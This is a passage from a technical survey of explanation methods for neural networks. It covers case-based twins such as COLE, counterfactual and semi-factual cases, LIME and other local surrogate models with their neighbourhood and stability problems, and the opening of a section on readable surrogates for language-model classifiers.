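2. Compute each feature's contribution to the network's output on every training case.
3. Compute the same contributions for the query, the new case that needs explaining.
4. Retrieve the training case whose contributions are closest to the query's.

For example, a model with two features might compute the score $2a + 0.1b$ and answer "yes" when the score is above 2. Feature $a$ then contributes $2a$ to the score, and feature $b$ contributes $0.1b$.

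| | $a$ | $b$ | Contribution of $a$ | Contribution of $b$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1.0 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | yes |
| Case 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | no |
| Case 2 | 1.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 3.1 | yes |

Plain distance between the feature values picks case 1:

$$\sqrt{(1.0-0.2)^2 + (5-5)^2} = 0.8, \qquad \sqrt{(1.0-1.1)^2 + (5-9)^2} \approx 4.0$$

Distance between the contributions picks case 2:

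$$\sqrt{(2.0-0.4)^2 + (0.5-0.5)^2} = 1.6, \qquad \sqrt{(2.0-2.2)^2 + (0.5-0.9)^2} \approx 0.45$$

Plain distance would therefore explain a "yes" with a case that the model classifies as "no". The gap of 4 in $b$ dominates the plain distance, although it changes the score by only 0.4. Putting both features on a common scale might also fix this example, but that would depend on how widely $a$ and $b$ vary in the data, not on how the model uses them.

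A feature's effect in a neural network changes from case to case, unlike in this linear example, so COLE has to estimate the contributions. Kenny and Keane tried three existing techniques: layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. All three divide the network's output among the input features. If the network has a separate output for each class, COLE uses the contributions to the predicted class's output.

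Single pixels mean little in an image, so the features are the 128 or 1,000 numbers (activations) that the network computes from the picture in a late layer. Most other methods that retrieve similar images compare these activations directly. COLE also takes into account how much each one contributes to the predicted class.

### Older ways to weight the features

Kenny and Keane compared COLE with four older weightings. Three use global weights:

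- Sensitivity sets a feature to zero and measures how much the network's predictions change.
- Perturbation shifts the feature up and down by 20% instead.
- Connection weights multiplies the network's own weights along each path from the feature to the output and adds up the products.

The fourth is the local method from Nugent and Cunningham's *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (2005). It fits a linear model around the query and uses the coefficients to weight the search for similar cases. It needs only the black box's outputs, so it works for any kind of model, whereas COLE as tested needs access to a network's internals.

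Its weakness is that the weights describe the network near the query, but the search applies them to cases that may be far away. Suppose a network ignores debts below 10,000, but larger debts strongly affect its output. For an applicant with a debt of 2,000, small changes in debt make no difference, so debt gets a weight of zero. The search may then return somebody with a debt of 30,000, whom the network treats very differently. COLE avoids this because it also computes the contributions for the past case. Debt contributes nothing for the applicant and a lot for the other person, so COLE measures the two as far apart.

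Nugent and Cunningham also questioned whether the nearest case is the best one to show. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), a version of Keane and Kenny's survey, describes their alternative, an *a fortiori* case, which lies closer to the decision boundary than the query. Suppose a bank approves a loan for an applicant with an income of 50,000. An otherwise identical past applicant who got the loan with an income of 42,000 supports the decision more strongly than one with 51,000.

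### How often the twin and the network agree

Kenny and Keane compared the weightings by fidelity, counting how often the twin's predictions from the retrieved cases matched the network's. They used seven tabular data sets and networks with one hidden layer. The connection weights method works only on the four data sets with two classes, so the last column, calculated from the published results, compares all the methods on those four.

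| Weighting | Mean agreement, seven data sets | Mean agreement, four two-class data sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain distance) | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Sensitivity | 0.944 | 0.952 |
| Perturbation | 0.949 | 0.966 |
| Connection weights | – | 0.954 |
| Nugent and Cunningham's local model | 0.933 | 0.960 |
| COLE with relevance propagation | 0.979 | 0.967 |
| COLE with integrated gradients | 0.987 | 0.977 |
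| COLE with DeepLIFT | 0.990 | 0.983 |

COLE with DeepLIFT did best overall, but most of its lead comes from the three data sets with more than two classes, where it matched the network on every test case to three decimal places. On the other four, it beat perturbation by less than two percentage points. Some of these differences amount to only a few cases. For example, the breast cancer figures are all consistent with a test set of 57 patients, on which COLE with DeepLIFT matched the network 56 times, perturbation 54 times and plain distance 51 times.

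The gains were larger on images, where the baseline was plain distance between activations.

| Images | Plain distance | COLE with DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.9962 | 0.9999 |
| Clothing (MNIST-Fashion) | 0.9517 | 0.9992 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10), 128 features | 0.8107 | 0.9972 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 features | 0.7832 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10, features from a large pre-trained network | 0.7048 | 0.9838 |

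Kenny and Keane chose data sets and test splits on which plain distance would struggle, so the gaps are probably wider than on an arbitrary collection. They also removed every training case that the network misclassifies. The twin predicts from the true labels of the retrieved cases, so a misclassified case would pull its prediction away from the network's. Removing these cases is reasonable for comparing weightings, and the ranking didn't change when they were left in. But agreement fell, so 0.99 overstates the fidelity of a twin that searches all the records.

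A builder could keep all the cases and label them with the network's answers instead. This should raise fidelity, but the explanation would be a weaker justification, because "the network also refused this similar applicant" is a weaker reason than "this similar applicant failed to repay".

The method requires little computation. On a laptop, computing the contributions took about 40 seconds for 67,557 positions from the game Connect-4 and just under two hours for 60,000 images with 1,000 features each. After that, weighting each query took less than 30 seconds, and searching took less than 0.05 seconds.

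Kenny and Keane followed this up in 2021 with four experiments. In a summary of both papers, Keane and colleagues report that contributions consistently produced good explanatory cases for both classification and predicting numbers, across several kinds of network. Kenny's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), concludes that these twins have the highest fidelity of the nearest-neighbour explanation methods it compares.

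### Other tests of likeness

Agreement on predictions is a narrow test of a similarity measure. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compares 14 measures against three minimal requirements, but does not include COLE.

The model randomisation test uses a similarity measure to rank the training cases by their similarity to a query, then replaces the trained network with one whose parameters are random and ranks them again. If the two rankings are much the same, the measure fails because it doesn't reflect what the network has learned. Distance between raw inputs fails because it doesn't use the network at all. Similarity computed over all of the network's hidden layers together also fails, even though it depends on the network's parameters. Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer passes.

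The identical class test checks whether the most similar training case belongs to the class the network predicts. The last requirement is stricter. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a network to tell them apart, and checked whether the most similar training case came from the same original class. For example, a frog is a poor explanation for a cat even when both belong to the same merged class.

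| Measure | Model randomisation | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence function | passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine between gradients | passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

The winning measure compares gradients, the directions in which two cases would push the network's parameters during training. A gradient depends on the case's label as well as its features, which probably explains much of the 99.6%. When matching the merged label was not enough to find the right kind of case, the best measure still picked the wrong kind a quarter of the time. The influence function, which estimates how much a training case affected the network's answer, did badly on both class tests. The training case that most affected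 an answer often does not resemble the query.

*A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations* (Bayrak and Bach, 2023) describes a twin that keeps a separate collection of cases for each class, with its own feature weights, and searches all of them for each query. If the most similar case overall has the class that the black box predicted, the twin presents it as support. Otherwise, it presents the case as a contrast, with a score for how similar it is. The twin supported 48 of 69 predictions about how much patients would use a back-pain app, and 1,930 of 1,950 predictions of wine quality.

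Bayrak and Bach score a twin by how close the share of black-box predictions it supports is to the black box's accuracy. They reason that a twin should support the black box when it is right, but their formula doesn't check which predictions the twin supports. If a black box is 77% accurate, a twin could support 77% of its predictions, including every wrong one, and get a perfect score, while a twin that agreed with every prediction would score lower.

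*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) still uses plain distance. To detect malicious circuitry hidden in chips, it retrieves the five nearest training examples for each logic gate. On average, 96.51% of these neighbours belong to the predicted class. Each neighbour comes with its circuit's name and its line in the design file, so an engineer can look at the original and decide whether the comparison makes sense, which isn't possible with a rule or a weight.

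### Cases that would change the answer, and cases that would not

For the query $(1.0, 5)$ above, lowering $a$ to 0.7 gives a counterfactual case, because the score falls to $1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9$ and the answer changes to "no". Lowering $b$ to 1 gives a semi-factual case, because the score falls to $2.0 + 0.1 = 2.1$ but the answer is still "yes".

The obvious place to look for a counterfactual is among past cases from a different class. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a counterfactual good if it differs from the query in at most two features, because people would struggle to learn anything from a long list of differences. They compared pairs of cases from different classes in 20 widely used data sets and found that, in nearly all of them, fewer than 1% of pairs met this standard. Treating values within 1–2% of each other as equal helped a little,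 and about 11% of cases in five data sets they studied further then had a good counterfactual.

Their solution is to reuse the few good pairs that exist. One of their examples is a man of 80 kg who drank six units of alcohol in an hour on an empty stomach and was over the driving limit. A man with the same details who drank for an hour and a half was under it. Suppose the query is a man of 78 kg who also drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach, and the network puts him over the limit. The method works as follows:

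1. Find the good pair whose first member is most similar to the query.
2. Keep the query's own values for the features on which the pair agrees (weight, sex, meal and units).
3. Copy the value that differs, an hour and a half, from the second member.
4. Give the new case to the network. If the answer is "under", the counterfactual is ready.
5. If the answer is still "over", try the durations of other past cases that were under the limit, starting with the one nearest to the query, until the answer changes.

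Steps 1 to 4 raised the share of queries with a good counterfactual from 11% to just over 40%, and step 5 raised it to just under 94%. The invented cases were on average 10–20% further from their queries than the natural ones. When both routes produced a counterfactual and Keane and Smyth kept the closer one, the average distance fell below that of natural counterfactuals on all five data sets.

This kind of explanation has an advantage over a tree or a retrieved case, because the network is used to check that the answer would change. But the check shows only how the network behaves. Keane and Smyth suggest the driver could learn from the example that waiting half an hour might bring him under the limit, which holds only if the network is right about alcohol. They also expect the invented cases to be plausible because every value comes from a real record, but the values are combined in new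 ways, and the method does not rule out impossible combinations.

Two other methods use more information from the network. Native Guide, for time series such as heartbeats, starts from the nearest past case with a different class. It finds the stretch of the series that most influenced the network and adapts it until the classification changes. PIECE works mainly on images. When a network classifies an "8" as a "3", PIECE finds internal features whose values would be unusual for an "8" and resets them one at a time, starting with the most unusual, to the values expected of an "8". The first version that the network classifies as an "8" is the counterfactual. The last version before the classification changes can serve as a semi-factual, which is related to the *a fortiori* case. A second network then generates the altered image.

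| Explanation | Method | What it takes from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Similar case | COLE | Feature contributions |
| Counterfactual, tabular data | Keane and Smyth's method | Answers only |
| Counterfactual, time series | Native Guide | Answers and the most important stretch of the series |
| Counterfactual or semi-factual | PIECE | Internal features with unusual values for the other class |

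### Does one twin capture the whole network?

Keane and colleagues view the twin as a proxy for the entire network, partly because the two agree closely. They also argue that a linear model can follow a curved decision boundary only over a short distance, whereas a nearest-neighbour search can follow it everywhere.

One difficulty is that the twin can't work without the network, whereas a TREPAN tree can classify new cases even after the network it came from is deleted. COLE needs the network to compute the contributions of every new query, and when there are several classes, it also needs the network's prediction before it can begin the search.

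The contributions also largely contain the answer. In the worked example they add up to the score, so two cases with similar contributions must have similar scores. For $n$ features, with $D$ the distance between contributions and $S$ the score,

$$|S(x) - S(q)| \le \sqrt{n}\; D(x,q)$$

The query's score is 0.5 above the threshold, so any case within $0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.35$ of it will get the same answer. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also divide the difference between the network's output and a reference value, so the same reasoning applies approximately to them.

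The effect is stronger with several classes. Suppose a network has two internal features, and scores class A at twice the first and class B at twice the second. An image with activations $(3.0, 2.9)$ is an A, and one with $(2.9, 3.0)$ is a B. Their activations are only 0.14 apart. But COLE compares the first image's contributions to A, $(6, 0)$, with the second's contributions to B, $(0, 6)$, and these are 8.5 apart. The search will therefore almost never return a B to explain an A, so the reader can't see that the decision was close. The lack of matches between classes probably also accounts for the near-perfect agreement on data with many classes. Kenny and Keane offer a related explanation, that the extra weights in the output layer separate the classes more sharply.

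High agreement thus confirms that the contributions preserve the information that determines the network's answer. The older weightings preserve less of it. But agreement is not evidence that the network compares new cases with old ones, or that the retrieved case had any part in the answer. On the thyroid data, plain distance matched the network on 98.8% of cases without using anything from inside the network.

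A more direct investigation comes from Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*. They take the network's last internal description of each case, fit a linear model on top of it to predict the return from each possible action, and rewrite the fitted score as a sum over all $N$ training cases:

$$\hat{Q}(x, \text{action}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i(x)\, r_i(\text{action})$$

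Here $r_i$ is the action's return in past case $i$, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the weight of that case for the query $x$. The rewriting is exact, but it amounts to reasoning from similar cases only if no weight is negative. A negative weight means that an action's success in a past case counts against taking it now, which is hard to present as a precedent. Yan and colleagues examined 250 decisions about bidding in an electricity market, and all 250 involved negative weights.

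On the same task, the network and an explicit case-based model chose the same bid for 95.9% of inputs. But for the "aggressive" bid, one of three possible bids, the correlation between the network's scores and the support from past cases was only 0.112.

They also built an artificial task in which they knew how much each past case should count. The method recovered the totals almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996, but the 30 cases it ranked as most important included only about 17 of the true top 30. Many different sets of cases can produce the same total, so even a twin that reproduces the network's scores may show the reader the wrong cases.

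### Guessing which likeness mattered

Even a well-chosen case may not show the reader which features led to the answer. Someone who sees only the query $(1.0, 5)$ and the retrieved case $(1.1, 9)$ can't tell whether the answer was "yes" because the values of $a$ are close or because both values of $b$ are high enough. They can tell if they also see the features' contributions, which are 2.0 and 0.5 for the query and 2.2 and 0.9 for the retrieved case. Showing contributions is harder with the 126 features of the Connect-4 data, and harder still with images, where the features are internal numbers without names. COLE rightly leaves features that the network ignores out of the search, but the retrieved case may still match the query on one of them by chance, and the reader may mistake that match for the reason behind the answer.

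*Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) warns that a person shown a case may not see why it is relevant. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that a degree of similarity is hard to interpret, since nobody has established how similar a case must be to explain anything. This matters especially when data are sparse, because the nearest case may then be far from the query, as *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) notes. A twin could at least report whether the retrieved case is much farther from the query than neighbours in the training data typically are from each other.

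For images, one remedy is to mark the part that influenced the classification. Kenny and Keane overlay a map of where the most influential internal feature is active. On a "4" and its three nearest cases, the map highlights the gap at the top of the digit. The nearest case from another class is a "9", in which a stroke closes that gap. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) extend this to several parts of an image at once and link each part to training cases that share it. They report that the highlighted cases affected how people judged ambiguous classifications, while the same cases without highlighting did not. The reader still has to name what the highlighted regions have in common.

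Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, select examples that are typical of a class instead of those closest to the query. The nearest cases to a misread character are often atypical too, and someone who doesn't know the script can't see that anything is wrong. Their method identifies the regions of the image that matter for each class, then picks the three training images closest to the class's median image in those regions. In tests on handwritten Kannada digits, these examples were further from the query than COLE's neighbours (average distance 6.87 against 4.92) but closer to the median image of the predicted class (4.14 against 5.55).

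People who saw the examples were better at spotting the network's mistakes. But the published ranking formula uses the class's median image and the candidate, not the query. If it ranks all the training images of the predicted class, as Ford and Keane describe, every character that the network classifies as a "4" gets the same three examples. These help the reader check the answer by showing what a "4" normally looks like, but they give no information about why the network classified this particular character as a "4".

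## Fitting a twin around a single prediction

Global twins often miss complex non-linear patterns, as *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) notes. A local twin avoids much of this problem because a curved boundary is almost straight within a small region, so even a very simple model can approximate it there.

### How LIME works

The best-known method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025).

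*LIME*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's online textbook, illustrates the method with a spam filter. The black box gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. LIME explains this in four steps:

1. Perturb: make altered copies of the comment by removing words at random.
2. Label: run the black box on each copy. In Molnar's sample, the probability is 99% for copies that keep "channel!" and 17% for copies that lose it.
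3. Weight: count copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. Here the weight is the share of words kept, so a copy with six of the seven words counts 0.86.
4. Fit: fit a linear model to the weighted copies.

A model that adds 82 percentage points for "channel!" and nothing for the other words reproduces the classifier's predictions for all the copies in the sample. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words, and for tables it draws new values for each feature.

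Formally, LIME looks for the twin that solves

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{G}} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(B(z) - T(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(T), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

- $x$ is the case to explain, and $z$ is an altered copy.
- $z'$ is a readable description of the copy, such as a list of which words remain.
- $B(z)$ and $T(z')$ are the scores from the black box and the twin.
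- $\pi_x(z)$ is the copy's weight, which falls with its distance $D$ from the case. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast: the weight is 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$ and 0.02 at twice that distance.
- $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of readable models, and $\Omega(T)$ is the penalty for complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite for any twin with more than $K$ features, so it acts as a cap. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so they use the lasso, a linear regression that penalizes the size of the weights and keeps most of them at zero. As the lasso penalty is reduced, features enter the model one by one. LIME takes the first $K$ and refits their weights without the lasso penalty.

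Fitting a twin around a single prediction can reveal that an accurate classifier relies on irrelevant features. In the LIME paper's example, a classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

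Ribeiro and colleagues also point out two limits. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches can explain that. And if the black box is very non-linear even close to the case being explained, a linear twin may not be able to match it there.

### One case, two neighbourhoods

Suppose a black box scores cases on two features with

$$B(a,b) = b - 3a + a^3$$

and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. The boundary is the curve $b = 3a - a^3$. The case to explain is $a = 0$, $b = 0.5$, which scores 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, spread the copies evenly over a square that reaches a distance $w$ from the case in each direction, and count them all equally. The best straight line through $a^3$ then has a slope of $3w^2/5$ (the average of $a^4$ divided by the average of $a^2$), so the twin is

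$$T(a,b) = b + \left(\tfrac{3}{5}w^2 - 3\right)a$$

| Reach of the square, $w$ | Weight of $a$ | Weight of $b$ | $R^2$ against the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2.24 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | +2.4 | 1 | 0.55 |

A higher $a$ counts against a "yes" in the narrow twin but in favour of one in the wide twin. Each is right about changes on the scale it was fitted to. Raising $a$ by 0.5 lowers the true score by about 1.4 and changes the answer to "no", as the narrow twin predicts. Raising it by 3 adds 18 to the score, and only the wide twin gets the direction right.

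In between, the two effects cancel and $a$ drops out of the explanation. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) finds the same risk in LIME, where some kernel widths can give an important feature a weight of zero.

### The choices that decide what the weights mean

In *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency* (2022), Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues divide a local twin into three parts that the builder can swap: the readable description of the case, the sampling of copies, and the step that produces the explanation. They warn that off-the-shelf settings may work badly for a particular problem.

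LIME's Python software sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. Molnar asks where the 0.75 comes from and calls the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with LIME on tabular data. The software also draws its copies from the whole range of the data, not from around the case. With 100 independent, standardised features and an average case, about two thirds of the copies have squared distances between 86 and 114. The default $\sigma^2$ is 56.25, so their weights lie between about 0.13 and 0.22. Most copies therefore have similar weights, which makes the "local" twin close to a global one.

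Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, observed this on artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents. They explained three cases from different parts of the data. LIME's boundaries had similar slopes for all three, although the black box's boundary ran in different directions near them. *Regional Explanations* (2026) likewise reports that LIME has difficulty detecting features that matter only locally.

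Laugel and colleagues instead grow a sphere around the case until it reaches a point where the black box gives a different answer, then sample evenly around that point. They scored each twin by how well it reproduced the black box's answers in a small sphere around the original case, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Data | LIME, default width | LIME, narrower width | Sampling at the nearest boundary |
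|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the four real data sets, narrowing the kernel barely helped, while moving the sample to the boundary helped a lot. Moving the sample also changes the explanation, because the weights then describe what separates "yes" from "no" at the boundary rather than how the case's score responds to changes. Knowing what separates the two answers is probably more useful to someone the bank has refused.

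*On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compares the neighbourhoods of six methods and finds no shared idea of what "local" means. One of the six, KernelSHAP, estimates SHAP contributions by fitting a linear model to copies that keep some of the case's features and replace the rest. With four features, a copy that keeps one of them gets the same weight (0.25) as a copy that keeps three, and a copy that keeps two gets half as much, so the weights don't measure closeness to the case. LIME and KernelSHAP gave conflicting explanations of the prediction for one person in census data. Neither explanation is necessarily wrong, since the two methods sample and weight the black box's outputs differently.

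The explanation also depends on the readable description. For tables, LIME can sort each feature's values into bins and record only whether a copy falls into the same bin as the case. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) explains one prediction of a linear black box twice, with four bins per feature and then with five. With five bins, all the weights were close to zero, in theory and in 100 repetitions. Five bins include a middle bin, which four do not, and when the case falls in it, the effects of copies with higher and lower values can cancel out.

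### Coverage: how far the explanation reaches

A twin that holds only in a tiny region matches the black box almost perfectly there but is almost useless. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, therefore consider coverage, the size of the region the twin is meant to describe, as well as fidelity and complexity. With less coverage, the builder can get a better match at the same complexity, or a simpler twin with the same match.

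They trained a neural network on the crescents and fitted linear twins to 2,000 points from circles of different sizes around one case. As the circle shrank, the match improved and the weight of the first feature changed from positive to negative. Below a certain radius, both stabilized. They then fitted 500 twins at every radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points, which shows how much of a change in the weights could be due to sampling. On medical data about diabetes, smaller regions gave better matches with fewer features.

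They advise looking at a range of radii instead of searching for a single correct one. A builder can also set a minimum match between the twin and the black box, then find the largest region that achieves it. In the worked example, requiring an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 limits $w$ to about 1.5, where the weight of $a$ is −1.6. The builder can then include the range in the explanation and say that, within about 1.5 of this case, a higher $a$ counts against a "yes".

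Because each twin covers only a small region, explaining the whole classifier takes many twins. *ExplainReduce* (2025) finds that many of them are redundant and that a small subset can serve as a global explanation.

### Local twins that bend

The other way to improve the match is to keep the region and use a more flexible twin. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) do this in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* with a method called HF-LIME. It draws copies directly from the neighbourhood, so more of them are near the case and they don't need to be weighted. It then fits a model made of several hinges, which together can follow a curve. Each hinge is zero up to a threshold and rises in a straight line beyond it, like a charge that applies only to debt above 10,000.

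Tests of HF-LIME covered five data sets, three kinds of black box and six kernel widths, and measured the typical error on 50,000 fresh points around each case. HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same sampling with a linear twin, had 47.0% less error than LIME, so most of the gain came from better sampling rather than from the hinges. HF-LIME had 32% less error than LEMON, which did better in two of the 90 settings and tied in five.

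LIME's results are sometimes suspiciously bad. For a neural network on breast cancer data, its error was 0.985 at the default width. Always guessing a probability of 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5, so the way LIME was set up or scored may have exaggerated the gap.

In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) use a different flexible twin. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the copies, convert it into a small neural network with the same tests, and replace each yes-or-no test with a gradual one. Training then adjusts all the tests together, whereas an ordinary tree algorithm sets them one at a time. Their black box was a neural network with four hidden layers.

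The table shows the $R^2$ of each twin against the black box on copies near the case. The last column is for *GLIME* (2023), which keeps the linear twin but samples close to the case.

| Data | Linear twin | Decision tree | Neural decision tree | Linear twin, local sampling (GLIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
| Iris flowers | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.640 |
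| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.420 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.510 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.590 |
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.465 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.907 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.913 |

The neural tree beats the standard linear twin on seven of the eight data sets, by a very large margin on California house prices. It loses clearly on Ames house prices, scoring 0.713 against 0.865. The average scores over all eight data sets are 0.51 for the standard linear twin, 0.66 for GLIME and 0.75 for the neural tree. GLIME's better sampling again accounts for more than half of the improvement. However, copies closer to the case are also easier to match, which helps GLIME if it was scored on its own copies.

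### What flexibility costs the reader

A linear twin with five features gives the reader five weights, each of which applies throughout the region. A hinge model has no single weight per feature, because the effect of debt, for example, depends on which thresholds the applicant has passed. Shrestha and colleagues say that it remains about as interpretable as a linear model, but they measured only how closely it matched the black box and how much that match varied, not whether people could understand the result.

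Their way of condensing the hinges into one number per feature also loses information. It treats each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and combines the contributions by feature. For an applicant with a debt of 2,000, the hinge that starts at 10,000 adds nothing to the score, yet its coefficient still counts towards the total for debt. A plot of each feature's effect, with the case marked on it, would serve the reader better.

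Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that people can still trace a path through the neural tree and read off rules, but this is only roughly true because a gradual test sends a case partly down both branches. For example, if income runs from 0 to 1 and the test is whether it exceeds 0.5, an ordinary tree gives an income of 0.6 a full "yes", or +1. At the sharpness they used, the gradual version starts at about +0.1 before training adjusts it. The answer then blends several leaves, so the single path the reader sees only approximates the twin, which itself approximates the black box.

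When explaining a single prediction, it therefore makes sense to improve the sampling first and switch to a flexible twin only if the linear one still matches the classifier poorly.

### Explanations that change from run to run

LIME generates its copies of a case at random, so a second run can give a different explanation. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one prediction by a random forest on breast cancer data. Each explanation used 1,000 copies and listed five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order changed.

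At each step, the lasso adds the feature most correlated with what the model has not yet explained. When two features are nearly tied, the choice between them depends on which random copies were drawn, so the explanation can change from run to run. Zhou and colleagues test whether the leading feature's advantage is statistically significant and, if it is not, calculate how many copies would make it so. If 1,000 copies give a p-value of 0.20 and the target is 0.05, about 3,800 are needed. If two features matter equally, no number of copies is enough, so the procedure needs an upper limit.

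*GLIME* identifies another cause. Many of LIME's copies are far from the case and get tiny weights, so the total weighted fitting error is very small and the penalty on large coefficients dominates the result. Sampling close to the case avoids this and needs far fewer copies.

Repeated runs are enough to check for this kind of failure. *OptiLIME* (2020) uses one index to measure whether the runs select the same features and another to measure whether they give those features the same weights. It then looks for a kernel width that balances stability against how closely the twin matches the classifier. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages the rank correlation between every pair of runs.

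Flexible twins can be less stable. On handwritten digits, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found that the similarity between runs was 0.98 for their linear twin and 0.82 for the neural tree. They suggest that the variation may help uncover a more faithful explanation. That could be true for a researcher who compares many runs, but an applicant normally gets an explanation from only one run.

Stability doesn't show that an explanation is right, either. DLIME, a variant without random sampling, scored a perfect 1.0 for stability on all eight data sets, but its $R^2$ on California house prices was only 0.26.

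### Similar cases with conflicting explanations

Two nearly identical applicants may get the same decision but different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this by dividing the difference between two explanations by the distance between the two cases, and searching the neighbourhood of a case for the largest ratio. Suppose two applicants are 0.1 apart and their explanations give income and debt weights of (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.6). The explanations differ by about 0.57, so the ratio is about 5.7. There is no general threshold for too high a ratio, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing explanation methods.

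Adding slight noise to an image of a handwritten digit barely changed the classifier's probability but dramatically changed LIME's explanation. LIME was especially sensitive because it assigns weights to whole patches of the image.

The black box can also cause a conflict. In the worked example, a small increase in $a$ lowers the score at $a = 0$ and raises it at $a = 2$, so a good local twin should give $a$ weights of opposite sign at the two points. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think someone debugging a model may want to see such irregularities, while someone trying to understand the underlying subject needs explanations that leave them out.

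An evaluator can often tell whether a conflict between two applicants' explanations comes from the fitting or from the black box by swapping their twins. If the first applicant's twin matches the black box around the second applicant about as well as the second's own twin does, the data give no reason to prefer either explanation, and the conflict comes from the fitting. If it matches much worse, the black box probably treats the two applicants differently.

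## Twins for language models

A twin for loan decisions can test income and debt because the application form lists them, but raw text is just a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of many thousands. The effect of a token also depends on its neighbours. For example, "bad" counts against a film in "a bad film" but not in "not bad at all". Building a readable twin for a text classifier therefore starts with finding a few variables that people can understand and that carry most of the information behind the classifier's decisions.

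### Variables from inside the classifier

J-Miner, which Gao and colleagues published in August 2026, takes its variables from the classifier's own internal states. The main experiments used a small open language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a separately trained version for each of six two-way tasks, such as telling spam from ordinary messages. The method has four steps:

1. Name the internal states. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. After the last layer, it converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. J-Miner applies the same conversion to earlier layers, after a correction for how those layers typically affect the last one, and keeps the three highest-scoring words at each position.
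2. Turn the names into yes-or-no variables. The variable "cash" is on if "cash" ranks in the top three anywhere in the message, in any of the last ten layers. J-Miner removes names that would give the answer away, such as "spam".
3. Select the variables that best separate the classifier's two answers, usually 16 of them.
4. Fit a rule to the classifier's decisions. This is either a scorecard, which adds up a weight for every variable that is on, or a logical rule with at most five conditions.

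For the selection, J-Miner compares how often a variable is on when the classifier answers "yes" and when it answers "no". Suppose "cash" is on for 60% of the messages that the classifier labels as spam and for 10% of the rest. The rule "spam if 'cash' is on" then matches 60% of the spam verdicts and 90% of the others, an average of 75%. In general, the best rule with one variable has an average match of

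$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert \pi_1 - \pi_0 \rvert$$

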